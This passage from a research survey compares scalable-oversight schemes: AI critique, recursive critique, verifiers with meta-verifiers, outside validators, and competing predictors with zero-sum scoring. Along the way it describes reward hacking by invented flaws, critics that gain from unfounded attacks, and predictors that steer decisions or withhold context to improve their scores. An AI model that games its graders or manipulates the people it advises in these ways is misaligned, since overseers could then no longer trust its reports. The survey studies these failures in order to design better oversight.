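CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 63 percent of the time. Some contractors were also given a CriticGPT critique to edit. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented problems and quibbles, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. OpenAI's announcement,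 *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed unaided reviewers 60 percent of the time.

Critiques also led reviewers to lower their ratings of ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not programs. When CriticGPT reported a problem, second reviewers who had its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

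The critics did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs passed all the tests, and could not run either one. The researchers had generated many programs to find one that passed, but only one critique of each. They suspect this imbalance was the cause, so a critic may need computing power comparable to the proposer's.

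These experiments also complicate the idea of a gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it can describe. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether a program had an inserted bug. Critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong. A detector's score is therefore an unreliable measure of what a critic could point out.

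### Adding more levels of critique

McAleese and colleagues used one level of critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether judging gets easier with each further level. A first-level critic sees two answers to a question, compares them and gives its own answer. A second-level critic also sees two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also sees two second-level ones. A critic may reject everything it reads, whereas the judge in a debate has to pick a winner.

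In the first experiments, 32 people with bachelor's degrees produced all the answers and critiques for sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In later experiments, language models produced the answers and the earlier critiques, and a person gave the final verdict. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

| Whose work people judged | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
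|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, school mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Other people, English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Smaller model, harder mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Larger model, harder mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Smaller model, harder English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Larger model, harder English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

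When people write the critiques, much of the improvement comes from having more work to draw on. A third-level verdict takes seven pieces of work, including the verdict itself. In school mathematics, a majority vote with the same total effort scored 85.9 percent using answers alone and 91.2 percent using second-level critiques. Third-level verdicts beat the better vote by 2.6 points, which is fewer than two of the 64 questions. In Chinese reading, a vote among first-level critiques scored the same as a second-level critique.

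The results with language models are more relevant to supervision, because the models were better at these questions than the people were. In mathematics, the larger model's first answers were right 63.3 percent of the time. People got 43.8 percent right by themselves and 70.3 percent after reading its answers and critiques. But the third level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. No one trained the models to win approval, so the experiment did not test whether people could resist critiques designed to mislead them.

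When Wen, Lou and colleagues removed the people, further levels of critique usually failed to improve on the models' first answers. On questions that a model often got wrong, a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B was right 98.4 percent of the time when both answers it reviewed were right, 55.5 percent when only one was, and 1.1 percent when both were wrong. The critic mostly endorsed whatever the two answers agreed on, and nothing outside the chain could correct it. The models were small and had no training for this task, so later critics may do better.

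### Verifying the verifier's criticisms

Mathematical proofs have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier that acts as both critic and judge. It lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If an expert gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

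1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it kept to the required format. This reward had a loophole. If an expert had scored a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by also giving it 0 and blaming a flaw that did not exist.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's reports on whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They used these ratings to train a second model, a meta-verifier, and changed the reward to

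(1 − |s′ − s|) × quality of the criticism.

The verifier could now earn 0 if it gave the right score but invented a flaw. The meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted experts' scores as accurately as before. Some of the gain might come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

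The proposer also had to criticize its own work. It wrote a proof, listed the flaws in it and predicted the verifier's score. Its reward was

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × quality of the self-criticism,

where s is now the verifier's score and s′ the proposer's prediction. If the verifier scores a proof 0, a proposer that claimed it was perfect earns nothing, while one that explained the flaw accurately earns up to 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so finding and repairing flaws pays better than merely admitting them.

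The formula rewards the proposer for admitting a flaw only if the verifier also finds it. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal error in a proof and gives the proof a score of 1. A proposer that says nothing about the error can earn 1, while one that admits it and predicts a score of 0 earns 0.76. The scheme therefore depends on the verifier still finding the proposer's mistakes as the proofs become harder.

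Shao and colleagues kept training the verifier on new proofs, in the last two rounds without human labels. For each proof, the verifier wrote several independent reports, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a flaw several times. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw survived, it received a 1, the top score. The procedure discarded unclear cases or could send them to experts. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and their quality checks showed good agreement with experts. But if every report misses a flaw, the faulty proof receives a 1 and the verifier is trained on that wrong label.

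Mathematicians also graded the finished system's best proofs, independently of the meta-verifier. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The automatic labels were therefore good enough to train a strong prover for contest problems, where experts can still check the proofs.

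### Checking the claimed flaw outside the game

An outside test can replace the second critic if each claimed flaw is simple enough. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one suspected flaw, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program fails. A separate validator then checks only that point. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the proposer gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic gains nothing by inventing a convincing flaw, because its reward doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

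For biographies, the validator compared the disputed claim with Wikipedia. Training on eight-sentence biographies raised the share of correct claims by an eight-billion-parameter model from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. As in the theoretical debate protocols, the critic reduces the work of checking by picking out the claim where a check is most useful.

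Wu and colleagues also tried the method with a critic that did not learn. On programming problems, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent as the proposer learned to avoid its habits. With a critic that kept training, the share stayed above 39 percent. In a biography experiment with a smaller model, the fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct claims, 82.5 compared with 81.7 percent, but the proposer achieved this by saying less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while those written against a learning critic averaged 21.6.

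The validator is the method's weak point. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims fell slightly below its level before training. An imperfect validator can still be useful, since the method improved average scores on programming problems even though the validator's verdicts there were noisy. But the validator can only settle disputes that depend on something it can check. A critic that finds a weak argument in a policy report, for instance, may have no single fact to submit.

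### Judging a critique by its effect

A critique can also be useful without identifying the exact flaw. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model suggest improvements, and the strong model revise its answer. The critique might only be that a case was missing or that the reasoning was incomplete.

On competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone got 40 percent right in one attempt and the strong model 71.7 percent. With the weak model's critiques, the strong model reached 75 percent. On a test of following instructions, critiques from a different weak model raised another strong model's score from 61.6 to 72.1 percent. Part of these gains may come from having a second attempt, which the strong model didn't get when it worked without critiques. The quality of the critiques also mattered. The strong model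 found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 83.8 percent of difficult science questions without critiques, 90.4 percent with them, and 83.3 percent when the researchers reused a critique that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one.

For training, Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and a separate check found the critique relevant. The strong model then learned to give the same answer without the critique that it would have given with it. The critic earned no reward and did not learn from the filter, so it had no incentive to deceive.

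Average accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 percent, but fell to 39.3 percent by the end of training. Instruction following improved more steadily, from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to supervise models on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge. But their filter depends on which revised answers are correct, so on a task without known answers, someone would still have to judge the revised answer.

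## When does competition make two predictors honest?

A predictor is scored against what actually happens, so it cannot improve its score by persuading a judge. But its forecast may change what happens. Inflation forecasts affect what people buy, and crime forecasts affect where the police patrol. A prediction is called performative if it changes the outcome it is about. When such predictions are possible, a predictor can raise its score by learning more about the world or by making the world easier to predict.

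To illustrate the problem, Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate. If the predictor forecasts 70 percent or less, they get no extra care and the risk is 90 percent. If it forecasts more than 70 percent, they get the care and the risk falls to 20 percent.

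The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 percent, and at that forecast the patients do not receive the care. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold.

Training that moves each forecast towards the observed death rate would not settle on the forecast with the highest expected score, because the forecast would keep swinging across the threshold. But a predictor that compares possible forecasts by their expected scores would find it. Developers could also accidentally select for such forecasts by training many predictors and keeping those that score best. Hudson adds that even a model trained only on past events, which it could not influence, might start to steer outcomes once people act on its forecasts.

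### Forecasts that nobody can check

The natural remedy is to ask for conditional predictions, one for each action the decision maker might take. A forecast affects the outcome by influencing which action the decision maker takes, and a conditional prediction already specifies that action. The hospital would ask for the risk with and without extra care, then decide whether to provide it.

However, the decision maker takes only one action, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. This gives the predictor a new reason to lie. If it honestly forecasts a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it, the hospital provides the care and the predictor's expected penalty is 0.16. If it claims that extra care would push the risk above 90 percent, the hospital withholds the care and never tests that claim. The predictor is then scored only on its accurate forecast of 90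 percent, which has an expected penalty of 0.09.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee an honest forecast from a single predictor if the decision maker always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the decision maker prefers.

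In their example, action 1 succeeds 50 percent of the time and action 2 succeeds 25 percent of the time. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better.

- If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes action 1, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- If it says that action 1 succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the decision maker takes action 2. The expected score is then 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

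The lie pays because action 2 usually fails, which makes it easier to predict. The predictor needs no preference for failure.

Othman and Sandholm constructed an asymmetric rule with the right incentives. But such a rule treats some outcomes differently from others, so the designer must first say how the outcomes compare. That is easy when the only outcomes are success and failure, but very hard when they include all the effects a new policy could have on a country.

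They also replaced the single predictor with traders in a market and found that a trader could always benefit from exaggeration. Such markets pay each trader for improving on an earlier forecast. That forecast may be worse for some actions than for others, so how much a trader can earn still depends on which action the decision maker takes.

### Adding a rival

Hudson's joint scoring rule removes the predictors' stake in the decision. With n predictors, predictor i receives

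Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − [sum of s(pⱼ, o) over all other predictors j] ÷ (n − 1),

where o is the outcome, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action taken, and s is a symmetric proper scoring rule. If an action is easy to predict, it is easy for everyone, so the advantage cancels out.

The decision maker also follows what Hudson calls an optimistic rule. When predictors disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example, with predictors A and B both honest about action 2.

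| A's forecast for action 1 | B's forecast for action 1 | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only A lies, it loses 0.22, because B's honest forecast still leads the decision maker to take action 1 and A's false forecast gets scored. If both lie, the decision maker takes the wrong action, but either predictor can gain 0.22 by telling the truth instead, so both lying is not an equilibrium.

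Hudson's main theorem generalizes this to any number of actions and outcomes and to two or more predictors, provided all the predictors know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and every predictor forecasts its outcome honestly.

The proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor never expects to score below zero, since no rival can expect to beat the truth. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor must expect exactly zero. This rules out lies in both directions:

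- Predictors might make a bad action look better than the best one. Suppose A and B both claim that action 2 succeeds 60 percent of the time. Either can switch to the true 25 percent without changing the decision, because the decision maker still believes the other, and gains about 0.25.
- Predictors might make the best action look worse than it is. A rival can then forecast it honestly. The optimistic decision maker takes that action, and the rival wins.

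The optimistic rule could be hard to follow in practice. If one predictor gives an operation a 90 percent chance of success and another gives it 10 percent, the decision maker has to ignore the lower estimate. Such disagreements do not arise in equilibrium, but real predictors may not have reached equilibrium.

Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors, if the decision maker's preferences meet a mild condition that anyone maximizing expected utility satisfies. With three or more predictors, averaging may fail because one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others' pessimistic forecasts about the best action. Picking a predictor at random and following its forecasts works with any number of predictors.

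Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves these results for every consistent set of preferences must use the same scoring formula, apart from an added term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build them in. The theorem does not cover asymmetric rules such as Othman and Sandholm's.

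### What remains uncertain about untaken actions

The guarantee is weaker for actions the decision maker does not take, because a predictor gains nothing by either lying or being honest about them.

Competition still limits how wrong these forecasts can be. In the example, B could claim that action 2 succeeds slightly more than 50 percent of the time, to get the decision maker to take it. B would expect a log score of about −0.69 and would gain if A's forecast for action 2 scored even worse. If the true success rate is 25 percent, A is safe from this tactic only if its forecast is between about 8 and 50 percent. For an action that succeeds 49 percent of the time, the safe range is only about 48 to 50 percent. Forecasts therefore have to be nearly accurate for close alternatives but can be far off for poor ones.

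Honesty about every action matters if the decision maker wants to use the forecasts for something else, such as training another AI system to propose good actions. Hudson considers a rule under which the decision maker takes an action the predictors disagree about, if there is one. This rule makes honesty the predictors' best strategy for every action, but if the forecasts contain even slight errors, the decision maker ends up taking an action at random.

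A more practical option is for the decision maker to choose at random among the actions they find acceptable. Under some conditions on the randomization, predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about every action that could be chosen. The decision maker never has to risk a disastrous action, and still learns which actions are too bad to consider.

Conditional predictions also leave room for manipulation if the actions are vague. A diner who asks only about restaurants still has to choose a dish, so a predictor could steer the diner towards a cheap one by forecasting a disappointing meal. Asking about every dish at every restaurant would solve this, but the list would be very long. Hudson proves that the decision maker can split the list in half, ask for forecasts about choosing from each half, keep the better half and repeat. A million actions would take about 20 comparisons.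 A shortcut is to ask a predictor, outside the competition, which action the decision maker will eventually take, then compare that action with all the others as a group.

### A test in a toy environment

Hudson tested the idea with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences calculated each action's expected utility from the most favourable forecasts, and was more likely to take actions with higher expected utility. Hudson deliberately used a training procedure that rewarded manipulation by adjusting each predictor partly according to how its forecasts affected the decision.

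Hudson compared ordinary training with two versions of the zero-sum score. In the exact version, a predictor competed against an identical copy of itself. Their scores always cancelled, but the training procedure treated the copy's forecast as fixed, so the predictor could still learn to do better. In the other version, the same model produced two slightly different forecasts through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

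With ordinary training, the predictor became the most accurate on the actions taken, because it steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy improved on both measures and utility kept rising.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. The exact version reduced manipulation about as well as training in which forecasts could not affect decisions. The dropout version worked faster and ended with higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over training without influence, but not over the exact version. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate predictor a reason to get the disputed action taken, which exposes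 the other's error.

The simulated decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen, so these experiments did not test the main theorem's case, in which the decision maker always chooses the best action. The results changed little when the decision maker considered only actions with above-median utility. Hudson acknowledges that the method needs testing in more complex environments, ideally with real data.

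### When predictors know different things

The theorem makes the strong assumption that all predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose that B wrongly believes action 2 succeeds only 1 percent of the time, while A knows that it succeeds 25 percent of the time. If both report their beliefs, the decision maker takes action 1 and both score zero. If A instead claims 51 percent for action 2, the decision maker takes it, and A expects to beat B by about 0.46. B has no reason to prevent this, because it believes A's forecast is far too high and expects to win. The decision maker ends up with half the chance of success that action 1 offered.

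Another difficulty arises when predictors have private information. The decision maker's choice depends on both forecasts, so it reveals something about what the other predictor knows. A predictor therefore scores best by forecasting an action's outcome given that the decision maker chose it after hearing both forecasts. That forecast may differ from what the predictor believes about the action itself. Hudson has looked for a rule that would make predictors with private information honest, and doubts that one exists.

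Using copies of one model largely avoids the problem, though copies may also find it easier to collude. The dropout experiment suggests that small differences between the copies do little harm. It is weaker evidence about two models from different companies, where one might know far more than the other about a particular kind of action.

### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

Even honest forecasts may leave out what matters or contain too much detail for a person to use. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace a software system.

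| Outcome | Value | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old system is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.6 compared with 7.45. If the forecasts merge the top two outcomes, which the manager then values at their average of 9.5, the old system still scores higher. If the forecasts also merge the two failure outcomes, valued at 2.5, the new system scores higher, by 7.75 to 7.4, because the manager can no longer see that the new system's failures are mostly major.

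Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single predictor choose the right level of detail. The manager cannot tell whether a simple forecast omits something important without seeing the full forecast.

Their solution is again to add a rival predictor. The first predictor proposes a way of grouping the outcomes, and the second may split the groups further. The first earns more for a simpler grouping, but if the second's split changes the decision, the first loses 4 points to the second, more than it can ever earn for simplicity. The first therefore does best by offering the simplest grouping for which no further split would change the decision. In a variant, the first predictor can reply with another split, which cancels the penalty if it changes the decision back.

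In one experiment, a model learned to reveal only the pixels that a judge needed to identify a handwritten digit. It revealed 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge was right more than 98.5 percent of the time.

In another experiment, language models that could not see two programs proposed tests to help a judge decide which was better. When the researchers just asked Claude Opus 5 for tests, it gave nearly 14 on average. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under two but made the tests less useful. Prompts that described the competition led to more accurate verdicts with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts. However, the researchers ran only the first turn, so the model was responding to a description of a rival rather than an actual one.

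They also trained eight open models with a version of the competition repeated over several turns. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and accuracy fell significantly in only one of the eight. These experiments show that competition can teach a model to select useful information, but they did not test whether it makes forecasts honest. To show that it does, Hudson and colleagues still assume that both predictors have the same beliefs.

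### An adviser and a forecaster

There may be a simpler way to use two predictors. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies how to pay a single expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The expert can have an incentive to recommend the best action if its payment rises with how good the outcome is for the decision maker.

Caspar Oesterheld has suggested splitting this job in two. An adviser recommends an action and receives a reward proportional to the value of the result. A forecaster predicts what will happen if the decision maker follows the recommendation, and a proper scoring rule sets its reward. The forecaster cannot influence the choice, so it has no reason to lie. This arrangement works even if the two have different information, which would undermine Hudson's guarantee.

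Hudson replied that this requires specifying what the decision maker values to reward the adviser. If people could do that properly, they could train an AI system to pursue those values directly. Oesterheld answered that the decision maker only has to rate one outcome, after it occurs. Under Hudson's scheme, the decision maker has to compare whole probability distributions, which may be enormous and could make a bad action look attractive.

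Hudson points out that rating an outcome afterwards is risky because the outcome might change what the decision maker values or their ability to report those values honestly. An adviser could then earn a high reward by influencing the person giving the rating. Hudson's scheme also works for people who do not maximize expected utility, such as someone who first minimizes the chance of a disaster and considers other benefits only to break ties. Oesterheld's arrangement seems better when people can rate results reliably and the two models know different things, while Hudson's is better when the action might corrupt the rating.

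### Removing the stake by chance or by training

Another way to get honest conditional predictions from a single predictor is to have the decision maker choose at random, with every action given some chance. If an action is taken 1 percent of the time, the predictor's score for that action counts 100 times as much. Each forecast then has the same weight on average, so the predictor gains nothing by changing the odds. But the decision maker has to know the exact odds and be willing to take even a catastrophic action if it comes up. Making the odds tiny reduces the danger, but training then needs an enormous number of examples before the action occurs.

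Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes from the start. The predictor is part of Scientist AI, a design from the research organization LawZero, and would learn from a fixed dataset to estimate how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the danger to a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then, playing for Brazil, throws the game. As a safeguard, it proposes consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of releasing a forecast never influence the training of the predictor that made it. Developers may not even use the outcomes of released forecasts to choose between saved versions of the predictor. They can add later events only to a new dataset for a new training run.

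Bengio and colleagues express this requirement as a mathematical symmetry. In a simplified version of their example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and forecasting a move to the right makes that move more likely. Many different forecasts can then be self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the counter to +5 by choosing among them. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because its forecasts must swap when left and right are swapped, so any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. The symmetry still allows steering towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

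A separate program decides which forecasts to release. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = the predictor's estimate of the probability if q is released.

In Hudson's hospital, no such forecast exists. Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the one that comes approximately closest. That would again be 70 percent, because the resulting risk of 90 percent is only 20 points away. A safety check called a guardrail withholds any forecast that would add too much risk of harm compared with releasing nothing. The guardrail might not help if patients without a forecast also get no extra care. The hospital would do better to ask for the risks with and without the extra care, since a predictor with no stake in the outcome has no reason to misstate them.

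The main safety theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which consequence-invariant training does not directly favour. But they have not measured either number, and they describe data preparation only as a set of requirements. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

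Whether this approach is enough depends partly on what a predictor learns from events it could not influence. Hudson warns that it might still start steering outcomes after release, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect this to be very rare. Hudson's second experiment gives their approach some support, since training without influence reduced manipulation that a predictor had already learned, though competition between slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and further.

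## How do the incentives of these schemes differ?

Debate, critique and competition between predictors all set models against each other, but they reward different things. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) notes that earlier debate experiments measured how much the debates improved the judge's accuracy. Accuracy does not show how much reward a model could get by misleading the judge, which matters because training pushes a model towards whatever is rewarded most.

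### A verdict or an outcome

In a debate, the judge's verdict determines the debaters' rewards. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* gives the example of a judge who is 75 percent confident in debater A's answer, which earns A a small positive reward and B a small negative one. The debaters can support their claims with scientific papers or with code that the judge can run, but this evidence affects the reward only by changing the judge's mind. Competing predictors are rewarded according to what actually happens. Once the decision maker has acted, the persuasiveness of a forecast does not affect its score.

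*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example of how an informant can profit by withholding context. A reader thinks an event has a 10 percent chance. An informant can make a claim that raises the reader's estimate to 40 percent, but it also knows context that would bring the estimate back down to 20 percent. Suppose the reader pays at once, according to how much the information seems to have improved the forecast. By the reader's own estimate, the claim alone raises the expected logarithmic score by 0.31, while the claim with its context raises it by only 0.04, so the informant leaves the context out.

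Rewarding the informant by results would reverse the incentive. The informant knows that the chance is really 20 percent, so it expects the claim alone to lower the reader's score by about 0.05 and the full information to raise it by 0.04. However, the reader has to wait for the event, and many questions have no event that would settle them.

| | Debate | Critique | Competing predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
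| What determines the reward | The judge's verdict on who won | The judge's verdict on a claimed flaw or, in some schemes, an outside test | The observed outcome of the action taken |
| What zero-sum scoring does | Gives each debater a reason to expose the other | Gives the critic a reason to look for flaws | Cancels any gain from steering the decision |
| Is honesty an equilibrium? | Yes, if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie | Not for the critic, if invented flaws sometimes fool the judge | Yes, if all predictors know the true probabilities |
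| Is it the only equilibrium? | Researchers hope so but have not proved it | No general guarantee | Yes for the action taken, but other forecasts can be false |
| What contestants must know | Where the other side is wrong, and how to show it | What is wrong with the answer, and how to show it | The true chance of each outcome |
| Questions it can answer | Those that arguments and evidence can settle for the judge | Those where the judge or a test can confirm a flaw | Those about outcomes that people will observe |

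### Two uses of a zero-sum score

Suppose two models both tell a judge that a bridge is safe, although each knows of a cracked support. If each earned 1 whenever the judge accepted its answer, both would do well by keeping quiet. In a zero-sum debate, their rewards must add up to 1, so each can expect 0.5 if both keep quiet. A model that instead admits the danger and points out the crack might win 80 percent of the time and earn 0.8 on average.

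The scoring gives each model an incentive to expose the other, but the judge decides whether doing so raises its score. If the judge finds the crack hard to understand and prefers the reassuring answer 70 percent of the time, the model that points out the crack scores only 0.3 on average, which is 0.2 less than it would score by keeping quiet.

A lone forecaster, by contrast, can raise its score by steering the decision towards the more predictable action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, it gains 0.13 this way. An equally well-informed, honest rival would gain the same 0.13, so subtracting the rival's score removes the forecaster's stake in the choice.

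The proper scoring rule alone makes honesty the best strategy for whichever action the decision maker takes. Subtracting the rival's score removes the reason to lie about the other actions, and Hudson proves that no symmetric rule can remove it without this subtraction. Debate has no counterpart to the proper scoring rule, because its reward depends on the truth only through the judge.

These claims all describe equilibria, which training may not reach. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on a more elaborate debate protocol and found that the models did not learn the behaviour its incentives favour at equilibrium.

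### What a false attack earns

The critic's incentives are easiest to see when the proposer's answer is correct. The critic can concede, or it can attack the answer with an invented flaw. Suppose that a successful attack earns 1, a failed attack earns 0, and an unfounded attack fools the judge with probability f. Then

- attacking earns f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0 = f
- conceding earns 0.

The critic does better by attacking whenever f, the share of invented flaws the judge accepts, is above zero. Even if the judge accepts only one in 50, the critic loses nothing on the other 49. Trained critics do make unfounded attacks.

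The proposer still has a reason to be right even if the critic always attacks. If the judge accepts false flaws with probability f and real ones with probability h, a right answer earns the proposer 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns 1 − h. With f at 0.1 and h at 0.8, a right answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. The proposer's incentive depends on the gap between f and h, whereas the critic stays honest only if f is zero.

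However, the critic's reports become less useful as the proposer improves. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are right and the critic attacks all 100. With the same values of f and h, the judge accepts 9.5 invented flaws and 4 real ones on average, so about 70 percent of the accepted attacks are false. Someone who used the accepted attacks to fix mistakes would mostly change right answers.

A penalty for failed attacks can help. If a failed attack costs c, attacking earns

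f − (1 − f) × c,

which is positive only if f is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). A penalty of 0.25 puts this threshold at 0.2, so an invented flaw with a 10 percent chance of success is no longer worth reporting. But the critic faces the same threshold for real flaws. If a flaw is so subtle that the judge would accept it only 15 percent of the time, the critic does better to say nothing. A penalty can therefore separate real flaws from invented ones only as well as the judge can.

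Two other remedies reduce f itself. Debate lets the proposer answer the attack, which lowers f if the judge can follow the answer. An outside test, like Wu and colleagues' validator, brings f to zero wherever the test is accurate. The critic then gains nothing by inventing flaws, and even a tiny penalty makes conceding strictly better.

A predictor that departs from the truth expects a loss instead. If an outcome has probability p and a predictor forecasts q, its expected Brier penalty exceeds that of an honest rival by

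(q − p)².

A predictor that forecasts 70 percent for a treatment that works half of the time has an expected loss of 0.04. This loss does not depend on f, so a more gullible decision maker does not increase the incentive to lie. However, the predictor loses nothing for a false forecast about an action the decision maker does not take.

### Questions that predictors cannot settle

Predictors have this advantage, but they can answer fewer questions. Suppose a company wants to know whether a program contains a hidden backdoor that would let an intruder in. A critic can point to the line of code that opens it, but two predictors asked whether the program will pass its tests over the next month can both honestly say yes. Hudson's scheme rewards predictors for forecasting what people will observe, so it gives them no reason to report a backdoor that nobody will notice in that time.

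Debate also needs some access to the facts. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, because neither debater can prove anything. They suggest letting debaters reveal small pieces of a source too large for the judge to read, such as part of a web page, as long as the debaters cannot fake what they reveal. The coin question would be easy for two predictors that had seen the coin, if someone checked it later to score them.

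The schemes also treat ignorance differently. A predictor scored by a proper scoring rule does best to forecast 50 percent for a coin it knows nothing about. In a debate, the judge has to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who would win a long game. One debater says that the game would take too long to settle. The two then play, with that debater trying to delay the end and the other trying to win quickly. A win within 100 moves refutes the claim of ignorance.

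Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know the answer. Irving and colleagues think developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often. Developers might not notice a debater giving a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance, if its opponent could not win by pointing this out.

Another problem for Hudson's scheme is that a person has to choose between the forecasts. If a policy has 20 possible consequences, a full forecast gives probabilities for more than a million combinations of them. Caspar Oesterheld worries that this too would reward misleading the reader, because the predictors would have an incentive to find actions whose forecasts look good, whether or not the results would be good. He thinks people are much better at judging a single outcome than a whole distribution, partly because they make systematic mistakes about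 risk that a predictor could exploit.

Hudson's theorem partly addresses this worry. If the predictors know the same things, neither gains by getting a particular action chosen, so neither has a reason to make it look attractive. But a predictor that knows more than its rival about an action still has the incentive that Oesterheld describes. And even if the forecasts are honest, a person who misunderstands them may choose the worse action.

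### Market making: forecasting the judge

Developers could turn a question without an observable outcome into a forecasting problem by asking what a judge will eventually think about it. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training a predictor to do this, with an adversary that tries to upset its forecasts:

1. The predictor forecasts what the judge will believe at the end of the process.
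2. The adversary writes an argument intended to change that forecast as much as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast. The process repeats until its forecasts stop changing.
4. The judge reads the arguments and gives a final opinion.

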